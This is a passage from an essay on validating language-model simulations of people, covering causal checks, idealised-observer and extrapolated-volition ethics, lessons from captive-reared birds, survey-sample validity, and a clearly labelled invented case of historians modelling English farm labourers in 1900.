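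Researchers can test a simulator by comparing its errors in the two conditions, or by comparing its estimated effect with the effect measured in an experiment. Both checks need people who faced the second condition. Without such people, researchers can still test the simulator on two situations that ought to give the same result, such as votes by show of hands in two similar halls. A simulator that predicts a large difference between the halls has failed this test, but one that predicts no difference may still be wrong about secret ballots.

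Laudy also claims that the framework does not need the standard assumption that people who faced different conditions were otherwise comparable once researchers account for known differences. This seems too optimistic. If some towns had chosen secret ballots, a simulator could match their results perfectly and still be wrong about the others, because the towns that chose secrecy may have been unusual.

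According to Laudy, no simulator based on a language model has yet passed the full set of tests for a specific causal question, but researchers are already using such simulators to explore conditions that never occurred. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs a simulated society up to a chosen moment, changes its surroundings in one branch, and compares that branch with an unchanged one. Some of their case studies check forecasts against real economic figures, such as an index of consumer confidence. These checks are a useful test of the unchanged branch, but no such figures exist for a policy that no government has tried, so trust in the changed branch depends on transportability.

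### People who know everything

Some philosophers define what is right by the reactions of someone who could not exist. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth argued that calling an act right means that an ideal observer would approve of it. According to a summary from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything, has no personal stake or strong passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth left out moral knowledge because it would be circular to define what is right by the approval of an observer who already knew what was right.

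The case for idealising is strongest when someone has made a simple mistake. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred wants box B in a clear sense, and we can check this by opening both boxes and asking him. Yudkowsky extends the idea to all of humanity and proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wished to be.

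*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to state a goal of this kind precisely. Roughly, the AI would pursue whatever a person would settle on after thinking in a hypothetical world with unlimited computing power. This would spare programmers from having to answer every moral question in advance. Christiano thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

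The main objection is that the idealisation partly creates the answer. Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education before he could say how to program one, and Yudkowsky accepts that different possible versions of him would probably write different programs. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in a mathematical puzzle. If education turns one into the other, whoever chooses the curriculum strongly influences what the "idealised" person wants.

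Christiano's proposal has the same difficulty. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, one participant accepts that the person's values might change during the process, for instance if they realised that the whole situation was hypothetical. Another replies that the person would have to build an environment to live in, and that early choices about it could affect later ones.

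*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes and tries to answer a related objection from the philosopher David Enoch. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If whatever the watch showed became the correct time, there would be no reason to replace the battery. Likewise, if an ideal person's preferences make something good, it is unclear why we should improve the person first.

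Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. The organisers can have people cleanse their palates between flavours, so that each person learns what every flavour is really like, without having a favourite in mind themselves. This answer works well for ice cream because cleansing someone's palate hardly changes what they like, but a thousand years of study might change it a great deal. The title of Enoch's response, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows that he was not persuaded.

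Sobel also doubts that philosophers choose these idealisations to get the answers they already want, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would prefer. That is a fair defence of their motives, but the same difficulty means that nobody could check a simulation of such a person.

A simulation could be accurate in a narrower sense if someone specified the whole procedure, including what the person reads, in what order and for how long. The procedure would then have a definite result, or at least definite probabilities for different results, that the simulation could match. But a match would not show that this procedure was better than one with a different result.

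If an invented person has only a short description, a simulation of that person can be checked only against what the description covers. Suppose a researcher describes a voter in a proposed country as a cautious shopkeeper. A simulation that makes her reckless is wrong, but the description doesn't cover her views on fishing quotas, so a simulated answer about them can't be right or wrong. If the country comes into being, researchers can survey its real shopkeepers and test the simulation like any other forecast.

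### What consistency can show

Yudkowsky suggests three measures for judging an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if nobody offered. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Researchers could test a simulated deliberator in a similar way, by rewording the question, changing the order of the evidence, or using a different model. Suppose they run 200 simulations of a person thinking about a moral question, each with the same books in a different order. If 110 runs end in yes and 90 in no, either the simulator is unstable or the answer depends on the order. In both cases, reporting one answer as what the person "would conclude" would be misleading.

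If 198 runs end in yes, the order of the books makes little difference in this simulator. But a program that always answered yes would be even more consistent, without representing anyone. Agreement between different models is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they tend to give similar answers anyway.

Distance is the most useful of Yudkowsky's measures while the person is alive, because someone can explain the result to them and see whether they accept it. Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. But this test measures agreement, and a persuasive enough explanation might change the person's mind instead of revealing what they already wanted.

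Yudkowsky proposes that an AI acting on such extrapolations should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, when spread and muddle are too high. He would also require much more certainty before the AI acts on a distant self's incomprehensible wish than before it heeds that self's warning. These are sensible precautions against unstable answers, but a simulator with a steady bias would have low spread and little muddle, so it would give the AI no reason to stop.

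## Which lessons from animals hold for AI, and what should a validation contain?

A released bird that forages badly goes hungry, whereas a simulator with a steady bias can give wrong answers for years without any visible failure. This is probably the biggest difference between animals and AI models as imitators, and it limits what model builders can learn from conservation. But some lessons from captive-reared animals are about how to interpret evidence, and these apply to models too.

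### Lessons that apply to both

An imitator may be capable of behaviour that nobody has prompted. Klump and colleagues note that wild ʻalalā in the late 1970s and early 1980s spent much of their foraging time flaking bark to reach hidden prey, but nobody reported them using tools. In captivity, 93% of adults used sticks when food was out of reach. Even this experiment probably missed some abilities. Of the tool users that the team tested individually, only 14% made their own tools, but they had little need to because the team had supplied plenty of ready-made sticks.

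In the same way, a model of the past could have learned modern ideas about disease that never appear when it answers questions about wages. Testers need to vary both the subject and who is asking, since a simulated labourer might answer a farmer and a fellow worker differently.

Imitators also pick up their teachers' own habits. Young honeyeaters that had only live tutors sang more like those tutors than like the average wild bird, and talkie started using numbered lists during training with an AI judge. A validation should therefore measure how closely an imitator resembles its teachers, as well as the population it is meant to resemble. For talkie, this would mean comparing its answers with Claude's as well as with period writing. *Chronologic* also raises the possibility that compressing many documents into one model reduces the differences between them.

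A good match on one measure is also weak evidence of a good match on others. The cranes that migrated well but lost most of their chicks are one example. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) found a similar pattern in models in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*. They gave four models descriptions of more than 10,000 working-age people who had taken a 2024 European Union survey about AI, then compared the models' answers with the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to individuals' answers, but on general attitudes its answers varied only 54% as much as people's did. GPT-4.1 mini was less accurate about individuals, but its answers varied 85% as much. Grok 4.1 Fast put education groups in almost the right order but made the differences between them more than three times too large.

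Some of this conflict is unavoidable. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained conventional prediction programs on other respondents' real answers. These programs predicted individuals better than any of the language models, but their predictions varied only about half as much as the real answers. The reason is that the total variance of the answers has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

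The variance in people's answers has two parts. The first is the variance between the average answers of groups that differ in what the program knows about them, and the second is the variance among people who look alike to the program. A program that makes its best single guess for each person reproduces only the first part. If that part is a quarter of the total variance, the guesses will have half the standard deviation of the real answers.

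For this reason, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues do not combine their measures into one score. They distinguish three kinds of validity: predictive (getting individuals right), distributional (getting the average and spread of answers right) and substantive (getting relationships right, such as differences between groups). They argue that a sample's intended use should determine which of these it needs.

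### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Captive-reared animal | Model of a past population |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour nobody demonstrated | Genes may supply it | Only guesswork from other people's text can supply it |
| Errors nobody thought to test for | May show up as hunger, injury or failure to breed | May go unnoticed indefinitely |
| Finding out what one teacher contributed | Takes another generation of young | Takes another training run |
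| Repeating a trial | Few animals, each changed by earlier trials | Any number of identical copies |

An animal can inherit behaviour that nobody has shown it. Uomini and Hunt (2017), in *A new tool-using bird to crow about*, describe an experiment in which Rutz and colleagues raised seven young ʻalalā away from any crow or person that used tools. Once the birds had sticks and fairly easy holes to probe, three of them succeeded, but only 13 times in 96 attempts. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that New Caledonian crows and Galápagos woodpecker finches also develop basic tool use without a teacher.

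Inheritance can even correct what an animal learns from a bad teacher. According to *Atypical birdsong and artificial languages*, zebra finches that grow up in isolation sing abnormal songs, but young birds that learn from them shift the songs back towards normal. The young birds copy the number of repeated syllables accurately if it is within the normal range, but reduce it if it is too high. A language model may also alter what it learns, but the labourers of 1900 had no part in shaping how it does so, so there is no reason to expect these alterations to bring it closer to them.

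Some inherited behaviour lasts a very long time. In *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022) report that California ground squirrels whose ancestors had lived without predatory snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years partly kept their defences against snakes, and some were wary of sticks that looked like snakes. But they describe the evidence as mixed on whether captive animals quickly lose such defences. Inherited behaviour is also better evidence of what a species can do than of how often it did it. Uomini and Hunt point out, for example, that it will be hard to show that wild ʻalalā habitually used tools.

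Releasing an animal into the wild tests it even when no record of its wild ancestors' behaviour survives. Appleby and colleagues report that most zoo-bred regent honeyeaters have failed to establish a breeding territory or pair with wild birds, which people could have noticed without recordings of wild song. But release is a crude test, because the outcome also depends on habitat and human help. Hawaii DLNR, the state's natural resources department, attributes the failure of ʻalalā releases in the 1990s to forest that lacked a complex understory, so the birds' behaviour may not have been at fault. The five ʻalalā on Maui have done much better, but with the help of feeders. Survival can show that an animal's behaviour works in a particular place without showing that it matches that of its wild ancestors.

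A model of dead people is not subject to even this test. Its users may abandon it if its answers seem wrong, but they judge those answers by modern expectations. A model that confirms a popular caricature of the past could therefore stay in use partly because it is inaccurate.

### What is easier with a model

Appleby and colleagues began with only two tutors and could tutor young birds only once a year. Model builders can remove one source from the training text, retrain and see what changes. Suppose a model estimates that 66% of labourers held some view, and a version trained without clergymen's writing estimates 55%. Including their writing raised the estimate by 11 points, but this does not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

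Twin models also make comparisons fairer. *Time Machine Experiments* compares talkie with an unrelated modern chatbot, but notes that talkie's web-trained twin would allow a closer comparison.

Builders can also put the same question to a thousand copies of a model, none of which has access to the others' answers. But the copies have the same errors, so running more of them adds no information about the people the model imitates.

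### An invented example: farm labourers in 1900

In this invented example, a team of historians builds a model to give the views of English farm labourers in 1900. The archive and all the figures are also invented.

The historians want to know whether labourers hoped their sons would leave farm work. They define the claim as the share of adult male farm labourers in England who, in 1900, would have told a trusted neighbour that they hoped so. A man might have given his employer a different answer. The historians need this share, and the difference between the low-wage south and the higher-wage north, for a book on migration to the towns. This use requires distributional and substantive validity, but not predictive validity, because the book makes no claims about particular men.

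They then list who is missing from the record. Their archive contains 40 million words about farm work from 1880 to 1910. Labourers wrote 3% of it, and another 12% is their words as recorded by other people. Farmers, clergymen, officials and journalists wrote the remaining 85%. Only 2,500 of about 500,000 labourers left an opinion on the question, and half of them belonged to a union, compared with 5% of all labourers. Men who found writing difficult are mostly missing, as are contented men, who had no reason to complain in print. With only 0.5% of labourers on record, bounds on the share of all labourers who held a given opinion would exclude almost nothing.

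Of the 2,500 opinions, 1,400 come from letters to union newspapers, 900 from witness statements to official inquiries, and 200 from memoirs and private letters. A random split would put letters from the same newspaper in both the training text and the test, and perhaps even two printings of the same letter. The historians therefore also train three versions of the model, each without one type of source, and test each version's estimates of opinions in the type left out.

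The historians also reserve three independent traces: farm account books, magistrates' court records, and interviews from the 1970s with people who grew up in labourers' families. Newspapers often reported court cases, so the historians remove those reports from the training text. The account books show what labourers earned and the court records show what they quarrelled with farmers about, so neither measures labourers' hopes for their sons. The interviews come closer, but they record children's memories of their fathers. A model trained only on text from before 1911 cannot have learned from these interviews unless later text has leaked in, whereas a modern model might have.

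### Fixing the choices in advance

Before running the model, the historians decide how large an error they can accept in a rehearsal on a known population. They allow 10 points for the national share, because the book argues only that the hope was widespread. They allow 8 points for the regional difference, because they expect a difference of about 15 and a larger error could hide most of it. As in an equivalence test, the error must stay within these margins even after allowing for chance.

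They also fix the model version, three wordings of the question, two descriptions of the speaker and four settings for how random the answers are, which gives 24 combinations. They commit to running all of them, using the median as their estimate and publishing all the results.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2026) shows why such rules matter. Cummins generated silicon samples of 85 real people in 252 ways, varying the model, its settings, the personal details it received and how the questions were grouped. Among the real people, belief in a just world correlated at 0.26 with a preference for one racial group over another. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18.

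Cummins also repeated part of a well-known silicon-sample study in 66 ways. The original study found a correlation of 0.72 between the patterns in the simulated and real answers. Among the 53 versions that produced usable results, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. A researcher who tried only one version could have concluded that the method worked well or that it hardly worked.

The real correlation in the first study is also uncertain, because the study had only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split these people into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. But chance probably does not explain the whole spread among the silicon samples, because they all imitated the same people.

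Picking the best version afterwards does not reliably solve the problem. The version that matched best in one half of the 85 people was off by 0.003 there and by 0.38 in the other half. The same approach worked much better in the second study, which used 500 people. Cummins advises researchers to fix the intended use, the human benchmark and the measure of success before they generate a sample. The imaginary historians have even more reason to do so, because they have no survey from 1900 to reveal a lucky choice. Their 24 combinations give estimates from 55% to 79%, with a median of 66%. Without a rule set beforehand, someone writing a chapter on rural despair could have reported 79%.

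### Running the checks

The historians start with the opinions they withheld from training:

| Opinions withheld | Number | Real share hoping sons would leave | Model's estimate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 250 | 69% | 68% | −1 |
| Letters to union newspapers | 1,400 | 77% | 66% | −11 |
| Witness statements | 900 | 59% | 68% | +9 |
| Memoirs and private letters | 200 | 54% | 67% | +13 |

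The model looks almost perfect on the random split, but when it estimates opinions in a type of source it has not seen, it gives nearly the same answer each time and is wrong by 9 to 13 points.

For the rehearsal, they use a 1947 survey of 2,000 farm workers, half from the south and half from the north. They train another version of the model on text from before the survey, with the same mix of sources as the 1900 archive. They keep the survey results hidden until the model has answered.

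| | Survey | Model | Error in points | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farm workers | 55% | 60% | +5 | 10 | Pass |
| South | 64% | 62% | −2 | None set | |
| North | 46% | 58% | +12 | None set | |
| South minus north | 18 points | 4 points | −14 | 8 | Fail |

Chance could change the national error by about 2 points and the error in the regional difference by about 4, so neither result is in doubt. The national estimate passes partly because a small error in the south offsets part of the large error in the north. The regional comparison fails because the model makes farm workers in the two regions far too similar.

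The historians suspect this is because outsiders wrote about "the labourer" as a single type. When they retrain the model without the outsiders' writing, the regional difference rises from 4 points to 11, which supports their suspicion. But they chose this version after seeing the survey, so they would need a second hidden survey to test it. They do not have one, so they drop the regional claim from the book.

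The independent traces give mixed results. The model's weekly wages are within a shilling of those in the account books in 11 of 12 counties, but what men earned does not show what they wanted for their sons. The model estimates that 20% of disputes with farmers were about housing, compared with 38% in the court records. In the interviews, 57 of 90 people (63%) remembered that their fathers had hoped their sons would leave farm work. This is close to the model's 66%, although people who left the land themselves may be more likely to remember encouragement to go.

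### What the historians can report

Across the types of source, the model's estimates were from 11 points too low to 13 points too high. The historians therefore report a range of 53% to 77%, and state their assumption that the model's error for labourers in general is no larger than these errors.

This assumption may be false. If contented men rarely wrote to newspapers or gave evidence, the true share could be below half. The interviews are the best evidence against this, because the interviewers chose people regardless of whether their fathers had left any writing. The book can reasonably say that the hope was probably widespread, but not that the validation proved it was the majority view.

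Finally, the historians decide which questions the model should decline. They keep only 8 of the 30 questions they had planned to ask. The model should decline questions about regional differences or housing, where it failed the checks. It should also decline questions about women who worked in the fields, who left almost no opinions in the archive, and about what any named man thought. After training the model to decline, the historians reword each of the 22 excluded questions in ten ways, and it still answers 31 of the 220 versions. They add a separate filter that catches most of these 31 and shows users the relevant archive documents instead.
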